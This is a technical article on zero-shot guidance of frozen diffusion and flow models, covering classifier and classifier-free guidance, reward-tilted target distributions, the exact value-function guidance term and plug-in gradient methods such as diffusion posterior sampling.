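# Zero-shot guidance of pretrained generative models

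## What it means to guide a frozen generative model

Zero-shot guidance, also called training-free guidance, is a family of techniques for steering a pretrained generative model toward a goal it was not trained for. The model's weights stay frozen, and only the sampling procedure changes.

Suppose someone wants a picture of an indigo bird from an image model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The model turns random noise into a photograph, but it takes no instructions about what to show. The person also has ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that is free to download and gives a photograph a probability for each category. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran essentially this experiment in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*. At each step of sampling, they calculated which small change to the unfinished image would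 raise the classifier's confidence in "indigo bird", and made that change before continuing. They did not train either network further.

One alternative to guiding a model during generation is to keep drawing finished images until the right bird appears. With 1,000 categories, that takes about a thousand draws, and rarer goals take far longer. *TFG* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used a classifier that knows 525 bird species to steer an ImageNet model toward particular ones. Without guidance, the model produced the requested species 0% of the time. Another alternative is to take any finished image and adjust its pixels until the classifier reports, for example, an indigo bird. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual result as a "fooling" image, which the classifier labels confidently but no person could recognise. The generative model therefore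 has to keep shaping the image while the classifier steers it.

The pretrained model is usually called the *prior*, as is the distribution $p$ of its samples. The *objective*, or reward, is a function $r$ that gives a finished sample a score, with higher scores being better. Here $r$ is the log-probability of "indigo bird". The *guidance strength* $\lambda$ sets the weight of the objective relative to the prior, and the usual formal target is $p$ reweighted by $\exp(\lambda r)$.

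### How a diffusion model draws a sample

Most work on guidance concerns diffusion models, which learn to undo noise. Training takes a clean sample $x_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The index $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to $T$ (pure noise). As $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ shrinks relative to $\sigma_t$. A neural network $\varepsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise $\varepsilon$ from $x_t$ and $t$. It cannot predict $\varepsilon$ exactly, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. Training on squared error therefore drives its output toward the average of all the noises that could have produced $x_t$.

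That average turns out to carry a good deal of information. As Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, show, dividing it by $-\sigma_t$ gives the *score*, $\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t)$, where $p_t$ is the density of noisy samples at level $t$. For an image, the score is a list of small changes, one per pixel value, that together move the noisy image toward where noisy images are more common. (It has nothing to do with a score in the sense of a mark out of ten; the objective $r$ supplies that.)

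From the score one can read off the model's best guess at the finished sample, by an identity known as Tweedie's formula:

$$\hat{x}_0(x_t) = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t] = \frac{x_t + \sigma_t^2 \, \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t)}{\alpha_t}.$$

The formula moves the noisy sample along the score with step size $\sigma_t^2$, then rescales it. The result is the *clean estimate*, the average of all finished samples that could have led to $x_t$, weighted by how plausible each one is. The formula is exact for the true score and approximate when a trained network supplies the score.

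The average of plausible samples may not itself be plausible. For example, if a prior produces only $-1$ and $+1$, equally often, the clean estimate is $\tanh(\alpha_t x_t / \sigma_t^2)$. This is close to $-1$ or $+1$ when the noise is light, but when the noise is heavy it is close to 0, a value the prior never produces. For images, the same averaging produces a blur.

Sampling runs the noising backwards. It begins with pure noise $x_T$ and repeats one small operation until $t$ reaches 0. In DDIM, a widely used sampler, the deterministic form of that operation is

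$$x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\,\hat{x}_0(x_t) + \sigma_{t-1}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t),$$

which amounts to guessing the finished image and then putting back slightly less noise than before. A model trained with 1,000 noise levels can often manage with 100 steps or fewer. Coarse structure appears early and detail late. Each step is also an opening for guidance, since whoever runs the sampler can alter the clean estimate, the predicted noise or $x_t$ itself before the next step begins.

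Flow models differ from diffusion models mainly in what the network predicts. They learn a velocity that carries noise to data along a smooth path, commonly $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\varepsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. If $v$ is the predicted value of $x_0 - \varepsilon$, the clean estimate is $x_t + t v$. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) gives this as the flow version of Tweedie's formula, using the reverse time convention. Guidance methods for diffusion models carry over to flow models with modest changes, and *TFG-Flow* (2025) develops one such adaptation.

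Language models that generate text token by token fit this pattern less closely. They factor the probability of a text into a product, $p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$, and draw one token at a time. An unfinished sample consists of the text's first tokens, without noise, and its possible continuations have no average.

### What counts as zero-shot

Guidance is zero-shot when three conditions hold together:

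1. The prior's weights stay frozen.
2. The objective arrives at sampling time, as a function that the prior never learned to respond to.
3. Nobody trains a scorer on noisy or otherwise unfinished samples.

It is easiest to see what these exclude by starting from Bayes' rule. For a condition $c$, such as a class label, the score of the noisy samples that belong to $c$ splits in two:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t \mid c) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(c \mid x_t).$$

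The pretrained model already supplies the first term. The second measures how a small change to the *noisy* image would alter the probability that it ends up in class $c$. An ordinary classifier can't estimate this well because it was trained only on clean images.

Dhariwal and Nichol introduced *classifier guidance* in 2021. They got the second term by training a new classifier on images at every noise level, then added its gradient, times a strength factor, to the score. A factor of 1 aims at the true conditional distribution, and larger factors give more typical members of the class and less variety. The prior stays frozen, but the classifier must be trained on noisy inputs, so a ready-made one generally won't work, as Ho and Salimans note in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation*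 (2026) states that with a ready-made classifier, classification errors rise with the noise and the guidance becomes erratic. The set of labels is also fixed once training ends, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) points out, so a new category requires a new classifier.

*Classifier-free guidance*, Ho and Salimans's own proposal, drops the classifier and trains the prior itself to accept the condition. During training they blanked out the label at random, so that one network learned both a conditional noise prediction $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, c)$ and an unconditional one $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)$. At sampling time they extrapolated from the second through the first:

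$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = (1+w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing).$$

The difference between the two predictions acts as the classifier gradient. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that guidance equivalent to $w = 0.5$ lowered the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images lie from real ones, from 9.62 to 2.27 for the image model DiT-XL/2. But $c$ has to be something the prior was trained on, so the objective is not introduced at sampling time in the required sense.

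The same is true of prompting. It requires no further training and leaves the weights unchanged, but it works only because the model was trained on captioned data, and it can specify only what a text encoder can convey. Ye and colleagues give a complex molecular property as an example of a target that cannot be put into words. Fine-tuning can accommodate almost any objective, but it changes the weights.

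These techniques can also be combined. Lee and Lee used classifier-free guidance, which is not zero-shot, to steer ImageNet models toward one of 30 bird classes from the models' training data. They added zero-shot guidance from a downloaded classifier to pick out one of 143 species.

Suppose a laboratory trains a predictor of human taste on finished pictures, and other people use it to guide their own image models. This counts as zero-shot guidance because the predictor was trained neither for those models nor for noisy inputs. If the laboratory instead releases a classifier trained on *noisy* images, guidance with it falls outside the definition used here, even though its users train nothing and Lai and colleagues call classifier guidance training-free with respect to the diffusion model. The definition excludes this case, regardless of who trained the classifier, because a noise-trained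 classifier estimates the missing Bayes term directly, and zero-shot methods have to find a substitute.

Training a new classifier on clean images for one particular task technically meets all three conditions, and the sampling algorithm would be the same. But "zero-shot" is then a loose description, because the objective needed a new scorer. By contrast, *No Training, No Problem* (2024) needs no training. It gets an effect like classifier-free guidance from any diffusion model by feeding the network a slightly wrong time step and using the difference in its output. However, it uses no outside objective, so it improves samples without steering them toward a particular goal.

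Guidance that requires no training can still involve tuning. Ye and colleagues chose their guidance strengths for each task by generating small batches, measuring the results and doubling whichever settings helped. They didn't change the model's weights, but the numbers they report come from settings fitted to the task.

### Where the idea came from

The recipe is older than diffusion models. It grew out of activation maximisation, in which researchers searched for the image that most excites a chosen neuron of a classifier, in order to learn what the neuron had come to detect. Left to itself the search ended in fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues wrote the cure as a product, $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, with one factor for looking like an image at all and one for looking like class $y$, and sampled from it by repeating the update

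$$x \leftarrow x + a\,\nabla_x \log p(x) + b\,\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) + \text{noise}.$$

Setting $a$ to zero and leaving out the noise recovers the earlier methods that produced fooling images. The 2016 paper approximates the first gradient as $(R(x) - x)/\sigma^2$, where $R$ is a denoising network. This is Tweedie's formula rearranged with $\alpha = 1$. The paper therefore already had the main ingredients of guided diffusion, but with a single noise level where a diffusion model has many. Applied to raw pixels, the method modelled the data poorly and moved too slowly between different images. The good results came from searching over the internal code of a separate image generator.

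The "plug and play" in Plug & Play Generative Networks refers to the freedom to swap the classifier. In the method's predecessor, a generator trained on ImageNet produced images of ballrooms and jail cells when guided by a classifier trained on scenes.

In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) applied the product to text, with GPT-2 as the prior. Before each new token, they adjusted GPT-2's stored activations, usually three to ten times, along the gradient of an attribute model. They used two kinds of attribute model. The first was a list of words on a topic, which meets the definition above because it has no trained parameters. The second was a single-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute, which doesn't meet the definition because they had to train it on GPT-2's internal representations.

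Classifier guidance brought the idea to diffusion models in 2021, but it required a classifier trained on noisy images. Graikos and colleagues removed that requirement in *Diffusion Models as Plug-and-Play Priors* (2022). They optimised the finished image itself, using the pretrained model's denoising error to keep it realistic and any differentiable constraint to direct it. Other groups kept the usual step-by-step sampler and applied an ordinary loss to the model's estimate of the clean image. *DiverAge* (2026), a paper on ageing faces in photographs, traces this second approach from diffusion posterior sampling, which was built for problems such as deblurring, to Universal Guidance, which accepts any differentiable loss.

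### Judging a sample before it exists

All of these methods have to cope with the same mismatch. The objective takes a finished sample, while the steering has to happen on unfinished ones. For a class label, the quantity inside the second Bayes term is

$$p_t(c \mid x_t) = \int p(c \mid x_0)\, p(x_0 \mid x_t)\, dx_0.$$

An off-the-shelf classifier gives $p(c \mid x_0)$ for any finished image. The integral averages this probability over every finished image that the current noisy image $x_t$ could still become, and estimating it directly requires running the sampler to the end many times at every step. A shortcut is to apply the classifier once, to the clean estimate $\hat{x}_0(x_t)$. But that estimate is blurry early in sampling, and Ye and colleagues observe that a classifier trained on few such images gives an unstable, noisy gradient.

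They also measured roughly how much the mismatch reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they generated 2,048 images per class and used a separate classifier to check the labels. Guidance with a classifier trained on noisy images reached 85% accuracy. Five existing training-free methods reached between 32% and 50%, and their own method, which includes those five as special cases, reached 52%. Repeating each denoising step four times, with fresh noise added back in between, raised that to 77.1% but took about four times the computation. The 33-point shortfall before the extra computation is large, given that CIFAR-10 is about as easy as image generation gets.

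Lee and Lee hold that guidance must act from the earliest, noisiest steps to be effective, because those steps settle the global structure. Waiting until the image is clear enough to judge therefore does not solve the problem. In Shen and colleagues' indigo-bird runs, the classifier's loss fluctuated through the same early steps and fell quickly only once most of the noise had gone.

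## The target distribution and the exact guidance term

To judge whether a guidance method works, one first has to say what it should produce. The usual answer is the *tilted distribution*,

$$p^*(x_0) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x_0)\, \exp(\lambda r(x_0)), \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p}\big[\exp(\lambda r(x_0))\big].$$

The target distribution multiplies each finished sample's probability under the prior by a factor that grows exponentially with the sample's reward. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) states the goal in this form. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) write the same formula with an energy, the negative of a reward, in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

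Tilting depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to $r$ changes nothing. If one sample scores 2 points more than another and $\lambda = 1$, tilting multiplies its odds against the other by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Doubling $r$ has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. Almost any $r$ works, provided that $Z$ is finite. For example, no tilted distribution exists for the prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ with $r(x) = x^2$ and $\lambda \ge 1/2$, because $e^{\lambda x^2}$ grows at least as fast as the Gaussian density decays.

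### Why the weights are exponential

Plenty of other increasing functions would also favour high-scoring samples. The exponential comes from an optimisation problem. Suppose we may pick any distribution $q$ we like, and we want a high average reward without straying far from the prior. A common measure of how far $q$ has strayed is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right],$$

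which is zero when the two distributions agree and large when $q$ concentrates on samples that $p$ rarely produces. If each unit of divergence costs $1/\lambda$, the problem is

$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[r(x)] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The tutorial *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) labels the two terms "reward" and "naturalness".

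Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, give a proof of a few lines that the tilt is the solution. From the definition of $p^*$, $\log(q/p^*) = \log(q/p) - \lambda r + \log Z$. Averaging both sides over $q$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log Z - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*).$$

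The first term on the right doesn't depend on $q$. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = p^*$. So the tilted distribution is the unique optimum, and the best value is $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log Z$.

Ordinary conditioning is the special case where $\lambda = 1$ and $r(x) = \log p(y \mid x)$ for some observation $y$. The tilted distribution is then proportional to $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, so by Bayes' rule it is the posterior $p(x \mid y)$. If the likelihood is a classifier, this posterior is the distribution of indigo birds. If the likelihood comes from a known measurement process, the posterior is the solution of an inverse problem such as deblurring. For deblurring with $y = \mathcal{A}(x) + \text{noise}$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the blur and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_y^2$, the reward is $-\|y - \mathcal{A}(x)\|^2 / 2\sigma_y^2$ plus a constant.

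In these cases $\lambda = 1$ is the natural choice because, as with classifier guidance, only that value makes the target the true conditional distribution. A learned predictor of human taste has no such natural scale, so the user chooses $\lambda$ based on how much departure from the prior they will accept for one more point of reward.

The formulation also assumes that each sample can be scored on its own. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Steepest Guidance*, point to goals for which this fails. Diversity is a property of a whole collection of samples, and the average reward of the worst tenth of samples depends on which samples fall in that tenth. For such goals the optimal distribution is still a tilt, but the function in its exponent depends on that distribution, which is not yet known.

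### Sampling from the tilt is not maximising the reward

Maximising $r$ differs from sampling from $p^*$ because it ignores the prior. It usually ends at a single point, which tends to be a fooling image when $r$ comes from an image classifier. A sampler for $p^*$ should return varied samples, including some with moderate rewards.

A one-dimensional example, which fits the Gaussian setting of Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, makes the difference concrete. Let the prior be $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and let the reward be $r(x) = -(x-3)^2$, which peaks at 3. Then

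$$p^*(x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - \lambda (x-3)^2\right) \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(1+2\lambda)\,x^2 + 6\lambda x\right).$$

Completing the square shows that this is a Gaussian with mean $6\lambda/(1+2\lambda)$ and variance $1/(1+2\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 1$ it is $\mathcal{N}(2, 1/3)$. A maximiser would always return 3, but the exact tilt centres on 2 because values near 3 are rare under the prior and the reward at 2 is already close to its peak.

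Changing $\lambda$ shows the trade between the two terms:

| $\lambda$ | Mean | Variance | Average reward | KL from prior | Prior samples above that mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −10 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | −7.08 | 0.13 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.75 | 1.22 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | −1.33 | 2.22 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 2.86 | 0.048 | −0.07 | 5.13 | 0.2% |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 increases the average reward by 8.67 points and the divergence by 2.22 units. Raising it from 1 to 10 increases the divergence by another 2.91 units but the reward by only 1.27 points. Most of the variety is also lost, and the variance keeps shrinking toward zero as $\lambda$ grows. Every row describes the exact target, so none of these effects come from errors in the guidance.

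The average reward under the tilt never falls as $\lambda$ rises, because its derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is the variance of $r$ under the tilt. As $\lambda \to \infty$, the tilt concentrates on the highest-scoring samples that the prior can produce.

### The exact guidance term

A diffusion model draws from a distribution by following the scores of its noisy versions. To draw from $p^*$, then, we need the score of the *noisy tilted distribution* $p^*_t$, which is what results from drawing $x_0$ from $p^*$ and adding the usual noise. Writing out that recipe gives

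$$p^*_t(x_t) = \int p(x_t \mid x_0)\, p^*(x_0)\, dx_0 = \frac{1}{Z}\int p(x_t \mid x_0)\, p(x_0)\, e^{\lambda r(x_0)}\, dx_0.$$

By Bayes' rule, $p(x_t \mid x_0)\,p(x_0) = p_t(x_t)\,p(x_0 \mid x_t)$. The factor $p_t(x_t)$ doesn't involve $x_0$, so it comes out of the integral:

$$p^*_t(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_t(x_t)\, e^{V_t(x_t)}, \qquad V_t(x_t) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(x_0)} \,\big|\, x_t\big].$$

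$V_t$ is the *value function*. Taking logarithms and differentiating removes the constant $Z$ and leaves

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p^*_t(x_t) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} V_t(x_t).$$

Lu and colleagues proved this result in 2023. The pretrained model supplies the first term, and the second is the exact guidance term. When $r$ is the log-probability of a class and $\lambda = 1$, $V_t$ is $\log p_t(c \mid x_t)$, and the equation reduces to the Bayes decomposition used in classifier guidance.

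*Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* calls $V_t$ the expected future reward. This description is useful but loose, because $V_t$ is the log of an average of exponentials, and a few high-reward outcomes can raise it far above the average reward. In the Gaussian example, when $x_t$ does not yet carry any information about the result, the average reward is −10 while the value function at $\lambda = 1$ is about −3.5. More precisely, $\frac{1}{\lambda}V_t(x_t)$ is the highest value of reward minus divergence penalty that a sampler starting from $x_t$ can achieve, and $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log Z$ is the same quantity for a sampler starting from scratch.

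For that example the guidance term has a closed form. With a noise schedule in which $\alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$, the finished sample given $x_t$ is Gaussian with mean $\alpha_t x_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, and the average over it works out to

$$\nabla_{x_t} V_t(x_t) = \frac{2\lambda\,\alpha_t\,(3 - \alpha_t x_t)}{1 + 2\lambda\sigma_t^2}.$$

Near pure noise, $\alpha_t$ is close to zero, and so is the push. More generally, $V_t$ is nearly constant when $x_t$ carries almost no information about the final sample, so guided sampling can start from the same noise as unguided sampling. At the end of sampling, the expression becomes $2\lambda(3 - x_0)$, the gradient of $\lambda r$. In between, the denominator weakens the push to account for the remaining uncertainty about the final sample. A method that evaluates $r$ at only one guess of the final sample omits this denominator, which makes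 its push too strong.

The value function can also have a nonzero gradient where the reward is flat. Dandapanthula and Boffi consider a prior with two equal modes, one on each side of zero, and a reward of 0 for positive samples and $-R$ for negative ones. The reward's gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so it can't guide sampling. But moving $x_t$ to the right makes the sample more likely to end up positive, which raises $V_t$. Exact guidance therefore pushes $x_t$ to the right, and the share of positive samples becomes $1/(1 + e^{-\lambda R})$, or 95% when $\lambda R = 3$.

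Lai and colleagues show that adding the gradient of a chosen loss to the score at every noise level does not, in general, produce samples from the tilted distribution, even with perfect scores and perfect numerical integration. The densities $p_t$ tilted by the loss have to fit together across noise levels as one evolving distribution, and for an arbitrary loss they almost never do.

### The same correction, one step at a time

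Many papers reach the guidance term by way of *Doob's h-transform*, a construction from probability theory for making a random process behave as if one had reweighted its outcomes. The function $h$ is $e^{V_t}$, the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ over all the ways in which a partial sample could end. At each step, the transform multiplies the probability of every possible next state by the $h$ of that state and rescales. In the notation of Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, with time running down to zero,

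$$p^*(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) = p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\, \exp\big(V_{t-1}(x_{t-1}) - V_t(x_t)\big).$$

In a simple example, a sampler first moves to state A or state B with equal probability, then to an ending. Every ending from A has weight $e^{\lambda r} = 1$. From B, one ending in ten, the good one, has weight 21, and the rest have weight 1. Then $h(A) = 1$ and $h(B) = 0.1 \times 21 + 0.9 \times 1 = 3$, so the transformed sampler goes to B three times out of four. Once at B, it reaches the good ending with probability $2.1/3 = 0.7$. Overall, it reaches the good ending 52.5% of the time, against 5% before. Tilting the finished outcomes directly gives the same number, because the good ending's weighted share is $0.05 \times 21 = 1.05$ out of a total of 2. The transformed sampler goes to B more often because the rare good ending raises the average weight there, even though most endings from B have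 the same weight as those from A.

The step-by-step form doesn't require gradients, so it also applies to language models and to discrete diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. *D-DOIT* (2026) proves the corresponding theorem for the discrete case. The guarantee assumes the true value function and exact reweighting, so it doesn't cover the learned approximation used in the paper's implementation. In continuous diffusion, the gradient appears because each step is a small Gaussian jump, and multiplying a narrow Gaussian of variance $s^2$ by $e^{V}$ shifts its mean by about $s^2 \nabla V$.

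Strictly, the h-transform should also reweight the starting noise, and this step can be skipped only if the finished sample is independent of that noise. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) gives this *memoryless* condition as the one under which the final distribution is exactly the tilt. If a sampler injects less randomness along the way, its finished samples still depend partly on the starting noise. Guidance then misses the target if the value function averages over that sampler's endings and the starting noise is not reweighted. Dandapanthula and Boffi calculate the error for Gaussians. By their formulas, if the starting noise accounts for half of the variance in the finished sample, exact guidance in the example above gives $\mathcal{N}(1.5, 0.375)$ instead of $\mathcal{N}(2, 0.333)$. They add that practitioners use such samplers anyway, because the memoryless schedule requires unbounded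 noise at the start and is numerically unstable there. A deterministic sampler can still reach the tilt if its guidance term comes from the memoryless process.

### Averaging over every ending

The formula for the guidance term is exact, but we can evaluate it only in special cases such as Gaussians. The value function, like the class probability of a noisy image, depends on every clean sample that the noisy one could become, and the clean estimate gives only the mean of those samples.

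One can try to estimate the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ by finishing the sample several times and scoring the results, but this is hard because the exponential lets rare endings dominate the average. In the Gaussian example at the start of sampling, with $\lambda = 1$, half of the average comes from endings above 2, the median of the tilted distribution, yet the prior produces such endings only 2.3% of the time. Twenty trial endings would all miss that region about 63% of the time. With images, the good endings can be far rarer, and if none of the trials contains the right species of bird, their scores are of little use for deciding which way to push the sample.

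A finite batch of endings gives an unbiased estimate of $h$, but as Takakura and colleagues point out, the log of that estimate is biased, so the guidance computed from it is generally biased too.

Lu and colleagues avoided these problems by training a network to predict the value function from noisy samples, up to a constant. With unlimited data and capacity, the network's gradient would be the exact guidance term. But each objective needs its own network trained on noisy samples, so the method is not zero-shot.

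### Is KL the right kind of closeness?

So far "close to the prior" has meant close in KL divergence. Moitra and colleagues object that no measure of closeness is canonical, and that different measures lead to different targets.

Their main alternative is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to carry probability to turn one distribution into another. In the squared version, moving a sample from $y$ to $x$ costs $\|x - y\|^2$, and the distance is the average cost under the cheapest plan. If each unit of this cost has price $c$, the best plan treats every sample separately. Draw $y$ from the prior, then replace it with

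$$T(y) = \arg\max_x \left\{ r(x) - c\,\|x - y\|^2 \right\}.$$

A KL tilt changes how often each sample occurs. A Wasserstein solution leaves the frequencies alone and changes the samples.

Moitra and colleagues compare the KL and Wasserstein versions on a prior with equal modes at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7, and the reward $r(x) = -0.15(x-2)^2$. The KL tilt with $\lambda = 1$ mostly reweights the modes, putting 89% of the probability in a mode at 2 and 11% in a mode near −1.5. For the Wasserstein version, they set $c = 0.15$, which gives $T(y) = 1 + y/2$. The mode at 2 stays there, the mode at −2 moves to 0, and both become half as wide. Each mode keeps half of the probability.

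The KL and Wasserstein solutions have similar average rewards, about −0.26 and −0.32, against −1.27 for the prior, but their samples lie in different places. About 34% of the Wasserstein samples fall within 0.35 of zero, in the gap between the modes, where the prior puts less than 1% of its samples. If the modes were two kinds of photograph, these samples would be blends of the two, which the pretrained model almost never generates.

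Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. Moving samples is natural for someone who wants small edits to existing designs, and an intermediate design may be perfectly good. For realistic images, the distance a sample moves seems to be the wrong measure of closeness, at least when it is computed pixel by pixel. A change too faint to see barely increases that distance, even if it flips the classifier's label, and this is how fooling images arise. KL has the opposite weakness. It ignores distance altogether, so turning a sample into a near-duplicate can increase KL as much as turning it into something unrelated. The choice of measure also affects which objectives an efficient algorithm can handle.

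A KL tilt multiplies the prior's probabilities by a factor, so exact guidance can make rare samples common but can't produce anything outside the prior's support. An observed rate of 0% in a finite batch, like the one Ye and colleagues found for their bird species, doesn't show that the true probability is zero, so guidance may still be able to produce such samples. If one picture is a million times less probable than another under the prior, an advantage in $\lambda r$ of about 13.8 (the natural log of a million) makes them equally common.

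The same arithmetic limits how much the prior can protect against fooling images. Suppose the reward is a classifier's log-probability, and a fooling image raises that probability from 0.001 to 0.99. At $\lambda = 1$, the tilt multiplies the image's relative odds by 990, which a good prior can easily outweigh. At $\lambda = 10$, the factor is about $10^{30}$. At high guidance strengths, even a perfect sampler of the tilted distribution may return images that the prior would almost never produce.

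## Gradient guidance through an estimate of the finished sample

The exact guidance term averages over every clean sample that the noisy sample $x_t$ could become. The most widely used zero-shot methods replace that average with a single estimate of the clean sample, $\hat{x}_0(x_t)$, and move $x_t$ in the direction that would raise the estimate's reward.

### One guided step

Suppose sampling has reached $x_t$. A guided step goes as follows:

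1. Run the prior on $x_t$ and compute the clean estimate $\hat{x}_0(x_t)$.
2. Apply the objective to the estimate, giving $r(\hat{x}_0(x_t))$.
3. Calculate how that value would change with $x_t$, which is the gradient $g_t = \nabla_{x_t}\, r(\hat{x}_0(x_t))$.
4. Take the ordinary sampling step to $x_{t-1}$ and add the shift $\eta_t g_t$.
5. Continue from the shifted sample at the next noise level.

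Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance*, write the generic version for a sampler whose next state is Gaussian, with mean $\mu_\theta$ and standard deviation $s_t$. With a reward in place of their loss, it reads

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t, t) + \eta_t\, g_t + s_t z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

In principle the theory fixes the step size $\eta_t$. Guidance adds $\lambda g_t$ to the score, which raises the clean estimate by $\sigma_t^2 \lambda g_t / \alpha_t$ and lowers the predicted noise by $\sigma_t \lambda g_t$. Putting both changes into the deterministic DDIM step gives

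$$\eta_t = \lambda \left( \frac{\alpha_{t-1}\sigma_t^2}{\alpha_t} - \sigma_{t-1}\sigma_t \right).$$

In practice, most methods treat $\eta_t$ as a free setting and tune it.

The Gaussian example from the previous section, with prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and reward $-(x-3)^2$, illustrates one guided step. Let $\alpha_t = 0.6$, $\sigma_t = 0.8$ and $x_t = 1$. The clean estimate is 0.6, with a reward of −5.76. The derivative of the reward with respect to the estimate is 4.8, and the derivative of the estimate with respect to $x_t$ is 0.6, so $g_t = 4.8 \times 0.6 = 2.88$. An unguided step to $\alpha = 0.8$, $\sigma = 0.6$ gives 0.96. With $\lambda = 1$, guidance adds $0.373 \times 2.88 = 1.08$, so the guided step gives 2.04. The next clean estimate is then 1.63, compared with 0.77 without guidance.

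### Where the approximation enters

The step would be exact if $\lambda g_t$ were the gradient of the value function. The two quantities differ only in where the average sits:

$$\underbrace{\nabla_{x_t} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(x_0)} \,\big|\, x_t\big]}_{\text{exact}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\nabla_{x_t}\, \lambda\, r\big(\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]\big)}_{\text{plug-in}}.$$

Exact guidance scores each possible finished sample and then averages the scores, while the plug-in version scores the average of the samples. If a noisy image could still become either a perched bird or a flying one, the plug-in version applies the classifier to a blend of the two.

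Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS), which Chung and colleagues designed for inverse problems such as deblurring, makes this substitution in its plainest form. For an observation $y$,

$$p(y \mid x_t) = \int p(y \mid x_0)\, p(x_0 \mid x_t)\, dx_0 \;\approx\; p\big(y \mid x_0 = \hat{x}_0(x_t)\big).$$

As Lai and colleagues explain, the approximation assumes that the possible finished samples are tightly clustered around their mean. That is reasonable late in sampling, when little remains undecided, but not early on. *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* (2026) lists a second approximation. DPS uses the trained network's output in place of the true mean, which is unknown.

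With Gaussian measurement noise, the DPS gradient is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_y^2} \left[ \frac{\partial \mathcal{A}(\hat{x}_0)}{\partial \hat{x}_0}\, \frac{\partial \hat{x}_0}{\partial x_t} \right]^{\top} \big(y - \mathcal{A}(\hat{x}_0)\big).$$

Read from right to left, the expression computes the mismatch between the observation and a blurred copy of the clean estimate, then backpropagates it through the blur and the denoiser, in that order. Practical versions replace $1/\sigma_y^2$ with a tuned step size.

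In a few cases the plug-in gradient is exact. For example, if the prior is Gaussian and the reward is linear, the possible finished samples have the same spread for every $x_t$, so averaging over them adds only a constant and doesn't change the gradient. For the quadratic reward above, the plug-in gradient is more than twice as large as the exact one.

### The cost of differentiating through the prior

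By the chain rule, the gradient has two factors:

$$g_t = J_t^{\top}\, \nabla r(\hat{x}_0), \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial \hat{x}_0}{\partial x_t} = \frac{1}{\alpha_t}\left(I - \sigma_t \frac{\partial \varepsilon_\theta}{\partial x_t}\right).$$

Computing $\nabla r$ requires backpropagation through the scorer, which is often a small network, while $J_t$ requires backpropagation through the prior, which is usually far larger. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, $J_t$ has about 39 billion entries, so software computes only its product with $\nabla r$. This still requires keeping the prior's intermediate activations in memory and running a backward pass, which typically takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. *When Test-Time Guidance Is Enough* (2026) describes this as a major bottleneck for large modern models.

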